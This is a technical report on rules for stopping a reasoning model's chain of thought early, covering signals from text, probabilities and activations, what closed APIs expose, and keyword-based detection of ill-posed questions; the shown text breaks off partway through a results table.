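# Early stopping of chain-of-thought reasoning with and without access to model internals

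## What an early stopping rule does and what it can read

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it gives its answer. The chain is often thousands of tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Early stopping means interrupting the chain and taking the answer the model would give at that point. It is meant to save money and time, since whoever runs the model pays for every token of reasoning, and much of the chain often comes after the model has reached its final answer. A stopping rule is a procedure for deciding, from the reasoning so far, whether to end it and answer.

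The idea of stopping a model's computation early is older than reasoning models. From 2016 on, as Dong, Qin and Shah recount in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), researchers attached small classifiers to the intermediate layers of neural networks so that easy inputs could skip the remaining layers. *EdgeBERT* (2020) applied this to sentences. After open reasoning models such as the DeepSeek-R1 series came out in 2025, researchers applied the idea to written reasoning, and by June of that year *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) had proposed three versions of it.

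### How a reasoning model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The software then picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

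Entropy is a single number for how spread out the probabilities are: H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ. If two tokens share the probability equally, H is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If one has 99% and the other 1%, H is about 0.06. When entropy is low, one token has nearly all the probability, but that token may still be wrong.

The model computes hidden activations before the logits. Each of its layers produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. The logits are computed from the last layer's vector, so the vectors hold at least as much information as the probabilities do. Reading that information requires training a small classifier, called an activation probe, on the vectors. The probe usually takes the vector at one chosen layer for the most recent token, as in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026).

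The layout of its output sets a reasoning model apart. In the template that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model writes its reasoning (the reasoning trace) between an opening and a closing tag, then writes its answer (the response). The closing tag is the end-of-thinking marker. It is a token like any other, so the trace ends only when the model produces it, and sometimes the model never does. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes evaluations of the 4-billion-parameter thinking versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two families of open models, in which the models reasoned without end on a noticeable fraction of prompts. The evaluators had to impose a cap of 32,000 tokens to get usable scores.

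### Why the trace runs on after the answer

Training partly explains the excess reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded its model for a correct final answer and for using the tags, but put no constraint on the reasoning between them. Longer reasoning helped the model answer correctly. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, accuracy on the 2024 AIME (an American school mathematics competition) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the average response kept growing. *DeepSeek-R1* lists as a limitation that the finished model still overthinks simple questions.

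Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* that a reward of this kind cannot separate useful reasoning from padding, because it credits the whole trace at once. If a trace reaches the answer at sentence 20 and spends another 30 sentences checking it, a correct result can reinforce all 50. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with such a reward and found the first sentence in each trace where a parser could extract the correct answer. Words related to checking and verifying became more frequent after that sentence as training went on. On the same question, successful attempts also repeated their answer more often than failed ones. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is keyword and repetition counts from one small model, and the accompanying derivation simplifies the real training algorithm.

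Asking a model to be brief does not reliably shorten its reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) collects cases in which models bypassed an instruction to answer directly, or discarded a correct answer given in the prompt and went back to reasoning.

Reasoning models can generate many more tokens than they need. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that 41–52% of the reasoning tokens in five models came after the model had already reached its final answer. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, sampled 128 answers after every line of a trace and found that accuracy levelled off early, sometimes within the first 10–20% of the allotted tokens. Both figures come from hindsight, but a stopping rule has to work before the trace is complete.

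Extra reasoning can also do harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, where the extra reasoning leaves a correct answer unchanged, from harmful overthinking, where the model reaches the correct answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. In the paper's tests of models that reason about images, harmful overthinking occurred on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones. This report says a model has settled when more reasoning would no longer change its answer, even if that answer is wrong. A model that has the correct answer halfway through a trace may not have settled.

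### The four parts of a stopping rule

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, break every such method into four parts: a function that picks the moments to check, a verifier that computes something from the reasoning so far, a test on the verifier's output, and an intervention that ends the reasoning. (They reserve "stopping rule" for the test alone; here the term covers all four.)

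The moments when a rule checks whether to stop are called checkpoints. Wang and colleagues place one at every paragraph break. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places one every 250 tokens. Dong and colleagues use 14 fixed positions between 0 and 12,288 tokens, closer together near the start. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule named DEER, which checks where the reasoning changes direction, at words such as "wait".

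At a checkpoint, the rule computes its signal, which may be a count of phrases expressing doubt in the trace, an entropy, or the output of an activation probe. Many rules use a provisional answer, obtained by cutting off the model's reasoning at the checkpoint and telling it to answer.

A rule usually stops the model at the first checkpoint where the signal crosses a threshold. Some rules have further conditions. PUMA, proposed by Min and colleagues, first waits for a reasoning step that adds nothing new. It then stops the model only if the provisional answer has a confidence above 0.98, is the same at the next such step, and has not lost more than 0.03 of its confidence in between. If no checkpoint passes the test, the model finishes its trace as usual.

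When reasoning is stopped early, the model still has to answer, so the common method is to insert the end-of-thinking marker into the text and let the model continue from there. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) adds a sentence before the marker saying that time is short and the solution must come now. Qwen's developers never trained the model to answer from unfinished reasoning; the ability appeared once it had learned both to reason at length and to answer directly. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a comparison of recent models that handle images and video, still uses this method, cutting each trace at up to 2,048 tokens and appending the marker for that model's format.

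Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model may keep deriving and checking in the response after the marker ends its trace. Models can also do this without an early stop. Dong and colleagues found that, on grade-school arithmetic, two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 closed their traces after 189 and 153 tokens on average and worked out the solution in the response, where a rule that watches the trace cannot stop the reasoning. Inserting the marker at token 0 also differs from switching off a model's thinking mode. Several models in *S1Arena-MM* were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate with the marker inserted there than with thinking mode off.

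The simplest stopping rule is a static budget, which sets the same token limit for every question. It has one checkpoint, and its only signal is the token count.

### One question, seven provisional answers

Dong and colleagues recorded what Qwen3-32B would have answered at successive points in its reasoning about a word problem. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the task is to find Allen's age in ten years. The ratio has 18 parts of 9 years each, so Allen is 99 now and the correct answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens.

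To get a provisional answer after B tokens, they gave the model the question and the first B tokens of its trace, followed by the end-of-thinking marker and the words "Final answer:". The model then completed the line, taking the most probable token at each step. They did this on a copy of the trace, so if the rule didn't stop the reasoning, the original resumed unchanged at token B+1.

| Reasoning tokens before the cut | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
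|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that stops at 256 tokens returns 112, which is wrong. A rule that stops at 512 returns the correct answer, 109, and saves the remaining 548 tokens, a little over half the trace, which the model used to confirm that answer. Stopping at 256 loses the question, meaning that the rule gets it wrong when full reasoning would have got it right. A rule's lost-correct risk is the share of all questions that it loses.

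The row of answers looks easy to interpret only because all of it is shown. At 128 tokens, the model had given the same answer twice in a row, but that answer was Allen's present age, before adding the ten years. A rule that stopped at the first repetition would have returned 99. At 768 tokens, the model had also given the same answer twice in a row, and that answer was correct.

### Read access and control access

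Stopping rules need different kinds of access to the model, which determines where each rule can run. A rule needs read access to get information from the model, and control access to cut the trace, insert the marker, ask for an answer, or resume the reasoning. Read access comes in four levels.

| What the rule reads | Example of a signal | Control it needs before it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the trace | frequency of phrases like "impossible to determine" | none |
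| Provisional answers | agreement between successive answers | cut, insert the marker, ask, resume |
| Token probabilities | probability of a provisional answer; entropy right after an inserted marker | usually the same, though sometimes one token replaces the answer |
| Hidden activations | output of an activation probe | none |

The wording and the provisional answers are both plain text, but they require different levels of access. The wording is available as soon as the model writes it, whereas a provisional answer doesn't exist until someone interrupts the model and asks for one. Dynasor, a rule that looks for matching answers, may interrupt the model as often as every 32 tokens, according to Tan and colleagues. Although Dynasor reads only text, it doesn't work on a service that won't let the user reopen a half-finished trace.

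A rule that reads hidden activations, by contrast, needs the deepest read access but can decide when to stop without interrupting the reasoning. It prompts the model for an answer only after that decision. This combination rarely matters in practice, because anyone who can see the activations is running the model on their own machines and controls it completely.

The access a rule needs also depends on what happens after the stop. Xie and colleagues built their rule for ill-posed questions, which lack the information needed to answer them. When phrases expressing doubt accumulate, the operator can end the reasoning and return "I don't know". This requires only a visible trace and the ability to cut it short. A rule meant to deliver the same answer sooner must also get the model to give that answer from a shortened trace. Before choosing a rule, an operator needs to know which of these operations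 the commercial providers permit and whether they show the real trace.

### Black-box and white-box

Papers divide stopping rules by the access they need, but they draw the line in different places. Xie and colleagues count a rule as black-box only if it needs just the text, because a closed service may withhold both logits and activations. Wang and colleagues also call a setting black-box when the text is visible but the probabilities are not, and they treat access to hidden states as a stronger demand than access to logits. Tan and colleagues classify DEER, which reads the probabilities of a provisional answer, as a method based on internal states, but Nguyen and colleagues classify it as output-based and reserve the internal category for methods that read hidden states and the like. Some methods that are "internal" in the first classification are therefore output-based in the second, so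 a finding that internal methods do well in one may not hold in the other.

Work on auditing AI systems adds a grey-box category between black-box and white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classifies access to sampling probabilities and neuron activations as grey-box, and defines white-box as full access, including the weights and the right to retrain the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also classifies both probabilities and activations as grey-box, while *Diff Mining* (2026) classifies output logits as grey-box and reserves white-box for access to the internals.

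From here on, a black-box rule means one that reads only text the model has generated, whether trace or provisional answer. A white-box rule reads the model's token probabilities (a probability rule) or its hidden activations (an activation rule). Neither term implies anything about control. A rule that mixes text and probabilities, as PUMA does, is white-box because it needs the probabilities to run. Wang and colleagues also test a setup in which a small open model, a proxy model, reads a larger model's text and supplies probabilities in place of those the larger model does not expose. This setup is black-box because it takes only text from the larger model.

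## Checking what a closed API shows and allows

Customers use a closed model through an API, and the provider decides what that API shows and allows. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw reasoning trace of their leading models. None of them documents a way for a customer to cut a trace short and get an answer from the unfinished reasoning. Every stopping rule described so far requires access to the raw trace, a way to cut it short and get an answer, or both.

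The entries below for the three closed services come mainly from OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*, as they stood in late 2026. DeepSeek's hosted API and a self-hosted open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) are included for comparison. The DeepSeek entries date from 2025, and any of them may now be out of date.

| Service and date | Reasoning trace | Token probabilities | Submitting a partial trace | Cancelling midway, and the charge | Effort or budget settings |
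|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026 | Hidden; summary on request | None for reasoning; an option for response text, unconfirmed on this model | No | Possible; charge undocumented | Effort levels, but not "none"; cap on total output |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, late 2026 | Hidden by default; summary on request | None | No | Possible; charge undocumented | Effort from low to max; cap on total output |
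| Google, Gemini 4, late 2026 | Hidden by default; summary on request | Undocumented; none on Gemini 3 | No | Customer can disconnect; pays for tokens already generated (forum reply, 2025) | Low, medium or high; cap on total output |
| DeepSeek API, 2025 | Raw, streamed | None | Yes, as a beta feature | Customer can disconnect; charge unclear | Cap on total output |
| Self-hosted open-weight model, any date | Raw | All tokens | Yes | Possible; costs the operator's own computing time | Anything the operator builds, including a static budget |

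### Reading a summary in place of the trace

OpenAI and Google return no reasoning text, but they add a summary if the customer asks for one. Anthropic lets the customer choose between a summary and an empty field, and the empty field is the default on its newest models. All three providers can also send an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer can pass back in a later request but cannot read. The customer pays for the full trace in every case. In a sample bill in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, reasoning makes up 312 of the 348 output tokens.

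An operator could apply a wording rule to the summary, but Anthropic has a second model write that summary, and the reasoning model never receives it. The reasoning model's next words depend on the hidden trace. The rule that Xie and colleagues built counts phrases expressing doubt, which a summary meant to preserve the key ideas could easily omit. An operator could set a new threshold for summaries, although their style varies between models. Summaries from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models open with a few lines that are more detailed, while Claude Mythos Preview's output is summarised from the first token.

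A summary also arrives after the reasoning it covers, though the lag may be short. Anthropic describes the added delay as minimal, and Google sends its summaries in instalments while the model is still reasoning. A bigger problem is that the customer can't tell how long the trace is so far. The length of the summary doesn't match the number of reasoning tokens it covers, and when Anthropic streams a response (sends it piece by piece as the model produces it), it reports the count of reasoning tokens only in the final event. A stopping rule therefore can't place checkpoints at fixed token intervals. With the empty field, nothing readable arrives until the trace is over, so the rule can use only elapsed time.

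### What changed after Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet used to give customers its raw reasoning text. Wang and colleagues (2025) called it the only closed model that exposed its full reasoning, and they fed its traces to a small open model.

Anthropic's *extended thinking*, a 2025 version of its guide, records that the company moved to summaries with its next generation of models. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning, while customers who wanted the same from Claude 4 models had to contact their account team. Anthropic's current table of thinking models starts at the 4.5 generation, and no display setting returns the raw trace for any of them. By default, models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return a summary, and later ones return the empty field.

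The providers explain these restrictions only briefly. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for summarising. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide written for its 2025 models, gives the reason as "for safety". OpenAI is more specific about a related rule. It removes encrypted reasoning from a conversation when the customer switches to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation's account, and calls this one of its safeguards against distillation (training one model on another's output). Google's guide gives no reason.

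Distillation is the most informative of these reasons, and it makes providers seem unlikely to return to showing raw traces. A provider has no obvious way to release traces for stopping rules while keeping competitors from training on them. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the response is not a supported substitute, because Anthropic warns that several of its current models may refuse such requests.

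### Token probabilities come too late or not at all

APIs that return token probabilities usually return them as logarithms, called logprobs. OpenAI's Responses API has an option to include logprobs for the response text. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that the option worked on GPT-4.1 nano, which is not a reasoning model. The API doesn't return reasoning tokens, so it can't return logprobs for them either. Anthropic has an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, it ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the field empty.

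Google has withdrawn access to logprobs in its newer Gemini models. J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash had returned them but neither newer model did. The reply on Google's developer forum was that this was intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. A second user reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface lacks the logprobs fields. Google's guide to thinking, which covers Gemini 4, doesn't mention logprobs.

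Probabilities for the response would be little use to a stopping rule anyway, because the model has finished the trace the rule was meant to shorten by the time the response begins. The operator could still use them to identify a doubtful answer and perhaps try again at higher effort.

### Why provisional answers are out of reach

Getting a provisional answer requires copying the trace so far and inserting the end-of-thinking marker. Customers of a closed API can do neither, because they never see the trace and the providers restrict what text customers can insert into the model's output.

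Anthropic requires the reasoning blocks of the latest turn to be unedited and in their original order. If the customer types text into an empty reasoning field and sends it back, the server ignores the text. Anthropic also rejects prefill, a request in which the customer writes the opening words of the model's reply, on Claude 4.6 and later models. Earlier models accept it only with thinking turned off. Google tells customers who manage their own conversation history to resend every reasoning block unchanged. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning, and from GPT-6.2 on, its API drops the reasoning if the customer has edited or inserted anything earlier in the conversation.

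OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes a newer feature that lets customers of the GPT-6 models send a new instruction while a response is still running, over a WebSocket (a connection that stays open in both directions). A stopping rule could use it to send "answer now", but the server finishes the current output item before it acts on the instruction. In OpenAI's sample output, all the reasoning before the answer forms a single item, so the instruction would take effect only after the model had finished the reasoning it was meant to cut. Steering may save more in agents, programs in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, because their reasoning comes in many separate pieces.

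Anthropic has a partial equivalent for agents. If a response hits its token limit soon after a tool call, the customer can return the unfinished turn unchanged and add a message, which could ask for an immediate answer, and the model carries on. Anthropic doesn't specify how much of the interrupted reasoning the model still has. The token limit is also fixed in advance, so the cut can't depend on the state of the reasoning.

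### Paying for a cancelled trace

Cancelling is the one form of control that closed APIs offer, though the procedure varies. OpenAI tells customers to close the connection to cancel an ordinary request. In background mode, which is for long requests, the model keeps generating after the connection drops, so the customer has to send a cancel command. According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, that command works only for background requests. With Anthropic's software library, the customer breaks out of the loop that reads the stream or calls an abort function.

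The cost of a cancelled request is harder to establish. OpenAI's guide to background mode explains both ways of cancelling but gives no price for a cancelled response. A user in the forum thread *Api Billing for streaming if I close connection midway* replied that closing the connection ends generation and that the customer may pay for two or three more tokens in transit, but could no longer find this in the documentation. On Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, customers pay for everything the model has already generated, delivered or not, according to a 2025 reply in *Do I get charged for generated tokens if client disconnects*. The closest rule Anthropic has published covers refusals. When the model refuses partway through, the customer pays for the output up to the refusal, according to a 2025 copy of *handle streaming refusals*. An operator should budget for every token generated before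 the provider's server stops.

A customer who cancels during the trace gets no answer for those tokens, because the response comes after the trace. The customer receives at most part of a summary and can't reliably resume from where the model stopped. In *Response Id for canceled streams before completion*, a user tried to continue from the identifier of a cancelled OpenAI stream and got an error that the response could not be found.

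To get an answer after cancelling, the customer has to send the question again, perhaps at a lower effort setting, and the model starts reasoning from the beginning. Suppose a rule cancels after 4,000 tokens and the second attempt takes 1,500. The customer has then paid for 5,500 output tokens and sent the question twice. Cancelling saved money only if the first attempt would have run well past 5,500 tokens, which the rule had to predict from a summary or the elapsed time. Cancelling is more likely to save money when no answer is needed, as with Xie and colleagues' ill-posed questions.

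Cancellation can fail on self-hosted models too. *The Cancellation Tax* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that vLLM, widely used open-source software for running language models, has a command for aborting a request, but the gateway in front of it may not send that command when a user disconnects. Hiding the rest of a trace saves no computation if the model keeps generating it. An operator who relies on early stopping should check that the hardware goes idle when the stopping rule triggers.

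### The rules that remain

| Service | Wording rule | Rule based on provisional answers | Probability rule | Activation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On summaries; can cancel but not answer early | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | On summaries; can cancel but not answer early | No | No | No |
| Google | On summaries; can cancel but not answer early | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek API, 2025 | Yes | Possibly, through the beta feature | No, though a proxy model could supply probabilities | No |
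| Self-hosted open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In 2025, DeepSeek's API streamed its reasoning model's trace in a separate field but rejected requests for logprobs. A beta feature let customers supply the beginning of a reply, including reasoning text. Because the trace was visible, a stopping rule could in principle read it, cancel the request, resubmit the partial trace as the beginning of a reply and collect an answer, though the operator would pay again for the re-sent text. The operator would first need to test that the feature still exists and that the model answers instead of resuming its reasoning. DeepSeek also publishes model weights, so an operator who finds the API too restrictive can run a model independently and use any kind of stopping rule.

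### What effort settings offer instead

Closed providers let the customer choose an effort level before the model starts, but do not offer control over the trace. OpenAI has up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Anthropic has up to five, and Google has three for Gemini 4, with medium as the default. Within a level, the model still adjusts its reasoning to the question. For example, Anthropic notes that at low effort Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. This adjustment is similar to a stopping rule, but the customer cannot see the signal or change the threshold. The strongest models also limit how low the setting can go. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none", Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject requests to turn thinking off, and the lowest setting for Gemini 4 is "low".

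Effort is only guidance, so the providers also offer a hard cap on output tokens. Unlike a static budget, the cap covers both the reasoning and the response, so if the model reaches it while still reasoning, the request ends without an answer. Google warns that the customer may then receive empty output and still pay for the reasoning, and recommends a lower thinking level to save money. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output when first trying its models.

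Some older models accept a separate reasoning budget. Customers can set one on Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but trying to do so on Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5 returns an error. Google lets customers set a budget from 128 to 32,768 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but warns that the model may use more or fewer tokens than that budget. For Gemini 3, it recommends reasoning levels instead.

An operator can still change the effort level between questions, but in long conversations this can mean reprocessing earlier text. Providers store a processed copy of that text for the next request to reuse, and changing the effort level can make the copy unusable. In Anthropic's demonstration, moving from medium to low effort made the server reprocess 3,546 tokens that the previous request had read from the stored copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a way to change effort between turns on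 supported models without this reprocessing. Either way, the new level applies from the next response, so it can't shorten a trace that is already running.

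## Stopping on the wording of the reasoning alone

A wording rule scans the trace as the model writes it, without interrupting the model to ask for an answer. Scanning text takes far less compute than generating it, so the checks add little overhead. Xie and colleagues designed their rule to halt the model on ill-posed questions, whereas Step-Tagging and REFRAIN detect signs that the model has found its answer and is now checking or repeating it.

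### Words that mark an unanswerable question

Xie and colleagues started from 200 problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, each paired with a version that keeps only the final question. For example, one original gives the number of eggs Janet's ducks lay, how many she uses and the price of the rest, while the unanswerable version asks only how much "she" makes every day at the farmers' market. Four open models reasoned about both versions of each problem, producing 800 pairs of reasoning traces.

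The researchers then trained random forests (classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees) to tell the two kinds of trace apart by the two- to four-word phrases in them. In five training runs on different parts of the data, 740 phrases were important every time. Most of them, such as "original problem", had nothing to do with doubt. The researchers kept the 102 that contained an entry from a hand-written list of words and stems. These phrases, which omit small connecting words, express impossibility ("cannot determine"), guesses about what the user meant ("forgot include") or missing information ("not specify"). More than half concern missing information. The researchers left out phrases whose only hint of doubt was a general word such as "maybe" or "wait".

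While the model reasons, a program scans the trace for these keywords. After each match it skips at least five words, so that one expression of doubt isn't counted twice. Xie and colleagues turn the counts into a decision in two ways. Both need only a calibration set of traces on answerable questions, so the operator doesn't have to guess how users will phrase unanswerable ones.

### Testing whether keywords arrive too fast

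The renewal rule halts the model when keywords arrive faster than they do in ordinary reasoning. The operator measures the gaps, in tokens, between successive keywords in the calibration traces. Call their mean μ̂ and their standard deviation σ̂. If the gaps are independent draws from one distribution, the keywords form what probability theory calls a renewal process. The number of keywords in the first t tokens, Nₜ, is then roughly normal for large t, with mean t/μ̂ and variance tσ̂²/μ̂³. The test statistic is the excess over that mean, measured in standard deviations:

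Zₜ = (Nₜ − t/μ̂) / √(tσ̂²/μ̂³)

Suppose the gaps between keywords average 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 500. After 2,000 tokens, the expected number of keywords is 4, with a standard deviation of 2. A trace with 10 keywords therefore has Z = 3.

The rule computes Z every 250 tokens. With a single check, a limit of 1.64 would wrongly stop 5% of ordinary traces, but each further check adds another chance of a false alarm. The Šidák correction therefore lowers the error rate allowed at each check to α′ = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/χ), where α is the error rate wanted for the whole trace and χ is the number of checks. With 20 checks and α at 5%, α′ is 0.26% and the limit rises to 2.80, so the rule still stops the trace with 10 keywords but not one with 9 (Z = 2.5).

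The 5% is only approximate because gaps in real reasoning may not be independent, checks on the same trace overlap, and nobody knows in advance how long a trace will be. Xie and colleagues set χ from the median length of the calibration traces. Using the 25th or 75th percentile instead made little difference, with the rule halting between 1.9% and 2.4% of answerable questions on average.

### A threshold from 99 ordinary traces

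The other rule, Maxwise, uses the density of keywords. At each checkpoint it divides the number of keywords so far by the number of tokens so far:

u(T; ℓ) = (keywords in the first ℓ tokens of trace T) / ℓ

For each of n calibration traces, the operator records Mᵢ, the highest density at any checkpoint. The threshold τ* is the k-th smallest Mᵢ, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The rule halts a new trace at the first checkpoint where the density exceeds τ*.

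With 99 calibration traces and an error rate of 5%, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. The threshold is therefore the 95th smallest maximum, and four calibration traces exceed it (barring ties). If the threshold is 0.004, the rule stops the model when it writes more than four keywords per 1,000 tokens.

The error guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new trace and the 99 old ones come from the same source, the new trace's maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, so the chance of halting an answerable question is at most 5%. This argument, a form of conformal prediction, requires no assumption about the gaps. It also requires no correction for repeated checks, because the maximum already covers all of them. With fewer than 19 old traces, the formula requires a rank that doesn't exist, so the rule never halts anything.

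The guarantee covers only answerable questions, so the rule could still catch only a small share of unanswerable ones. It also no longer holds when users' questions differ from the calibration questions, as they usually will. When the guarantee holds, it also limits the lost-correct risk, because if the operator returns "I don't know" after every halt, the rule can lose correct answers only on answerable questions that it halts.

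### Error rates and the comparison with other signals

Xie and colleagues tested 12 open models on four sets of maths questions. GSM-MC removes one key quantity from GSM8K problems, UMWP draws on other elementary word problems, MiP removes premises from harder problems, and the MMLU questions cover high-school and college maths. They calibrated on 200 other GSM8K problems, aiming for a 5% error rate. The false-positive rate is the share of answerable questions on which a rule halts the model, and power is the share of ill-posed questions on which it does so.

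They also ran three other signals through the Maxwise procedure, or a near copy of it, for comparison: confidence in a provisional answer (the signal DEER uses), the entropy of provisional answers, and the length of the trace. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the power, both in per cent.

| Signal | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, renewal | 3.8 / 69.8 | 2.9 / 46.8 | 1.1 / 71.2 | 0.8 / 66.4 |
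| Keywords, Maxwise | 5.4 / 70.9 | 5.5 / 48.7 | 3.2 / 73.4 | 2.6 / 75.3 |
| DEER confidence | 5.1 / 37.3 | 2.1 / 18.9 | 16.7 / 62.3 | 20.2 / 52.6 |
| Entropy | 4.8 / 44.9 | 1.3 / 15.3 | 19.4 / 55.5 | 2.6 / 15.3 |
| Trace length | 4.5 / 32.2 | 0.6 / 8.6 | 20.7 / 61.5 | 12.9 / 39.9 |

The keyword rules caught more ill-posed questions on every set and stayed near or below the 5% target. On ill-posed questions, the renewal rule saved 38–63% of the tokens and Maxwise saved 41–70%. Prompts that invited the models to admit uncertainty or criticise the question were far less effective, with the models declining to answer at most 15% of ill-posed questions.

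DEER's poor results here are not evidence that it is bad at detecting finished answers, which is its intended use. It measures the model's confidence in a provisional answer, and that confidence can be low because a question is hard or because it is ill-posed. A threshold calibrated on easy word problems therefore halts harder problems that the model could have solved. The table supports using keywords to detect missing information, but it does not show which signal best detects a finished answer.

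Xie and colleagues trained activation probes on four of the models, using 100 pairs of GSM8K questions, one answerable and one not. On MiP and MMLU, the probes caught 87–98% of ill-posed questions but also halted 31–44% of answerable ones. Maxwise on the same models caught 73–86% and halted 1–6%. When the researchers restricted the probe to a single direction in the activations, it halted only 2–21% of answerable questions. For DeepSeek-14B on MMLU, this simpler probe beat Maxwise on both measures, catching 87% of ill-posed questions against 76% and halting 2.3% of answerable ones against 3.0%. They treat it as a diagnostic, not a recommended method, but the result suggests that the original probe failed partly because it had fitted details of GSM8K, and not because the activations lacked the information.

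The keyword rule's usefulness depends heavily on how many questions are ill-posed. If 100 of every 1,000 are, then at the GSM-MC rates Maxwise halts 71 of them and 49 of the 900 answerable questions, so about four in ten of its "I don't know" replies are mistakes. It saves 63% of the tokens on the ill-posed questions, which is about 6% of the total if the traces are of similar length. The savings are even smaller on ordinary benchmarks. In their audit of ten methods, Nguyen and colleagues found that this rule kept accuracy close to that of full reasoning but saved few tokens.

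### Models and subjects that the keywords miss

The averages hide large differences between models. On UMWP, Maxwise caught 74% of ill-posed questions for MiMo-7B but only 4% for DeepSeek-32B and 8% for Skywork-32B. MiMo-7B also had a false-positive rate of 14%, nearly three times the target. Some misses occur because many UMWP traces from the DeepSeek and Skywork families end before the first checkpoint at 250 tokens. Checking every 100 tokens raises both the power of Maxwise and its false-positive rate.

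Wording probably accounts for much of the rest. Xie and colleagues estimated how much a text-only rule could catch by training a random forest on the labelled test questions. For DeepSeek-32B and Skywork-32B on UMWP, it caught 46% and 47% of ill-posed questions at a 5% false-positive rate. The traces from these two models did differ in wording, but the 102 phrases missed most of the difference. Across all models and maths sets, though, the keyword rules reached 82–85% of the classifier's power.

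They reached only 47–59% of it on science questions, where Maxwise detected 32% of ill-posed questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and 31% from the non-maths part of Humanity's Last Exam. Some of those questions were still answerable without their context because the answer options gave enough information. But these questions explain little of the drop. GPT-5.4 Pro judged 43 of 50 sampled GPQA questions to be truly unanswerable, and on those 43, Maxwise's power rose only from 31% to 36%.

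Vocabulary matters more. When the researchers repeated the keyword search on GPQA traces, they got 51 phrases, only 16 of which were on the GSM8K list. The new list raised the renewal rule's power on Humanity's Last Exam from 25% to 34%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 4.8% to 7.8%. An operator in a new field should therefore expect to rebuild the list as well as reset the threshold. But even the classifier trained on the test questions caught only about 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, which suggests that the models often didn't write their doubt down in any recognisable form.

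### Counting the steps that check an answer

To save tokens on answerable questions, a rule has to detect when the useful work is over. *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025) splits the trace into steps at blank lines and labels each step with one of 13 types, such as restating the problem, substituting into a formula, verifying or self-talk. GPT-4o-mini supplied the types and the training labels, but it needs nearly a second per step, so a small text classifier, BERT, does the labelling during use. The operator picks one type, usually verification or self-talk, and limits how many steps of that type are allowed. When the count passes the limit, the rule cuts the trace and gives the model 100 tokens to answer. The rule reads only text, but it needs control access to cut the trace and make the model answer.

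The researchers tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and QwQ-32B. They chose limits that should keep 95%, 90% or 85% of full accuracy, judging by training questions. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter model, the only one they ran on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with full reasoning | With the 95% limit (tokens saved) | With the 85% limit (tokens saved) |
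|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.0% | 86.5% (30%) | 52.7% (43%) |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 92.3% | 90.9% (16%) | 82.7% (36%) |
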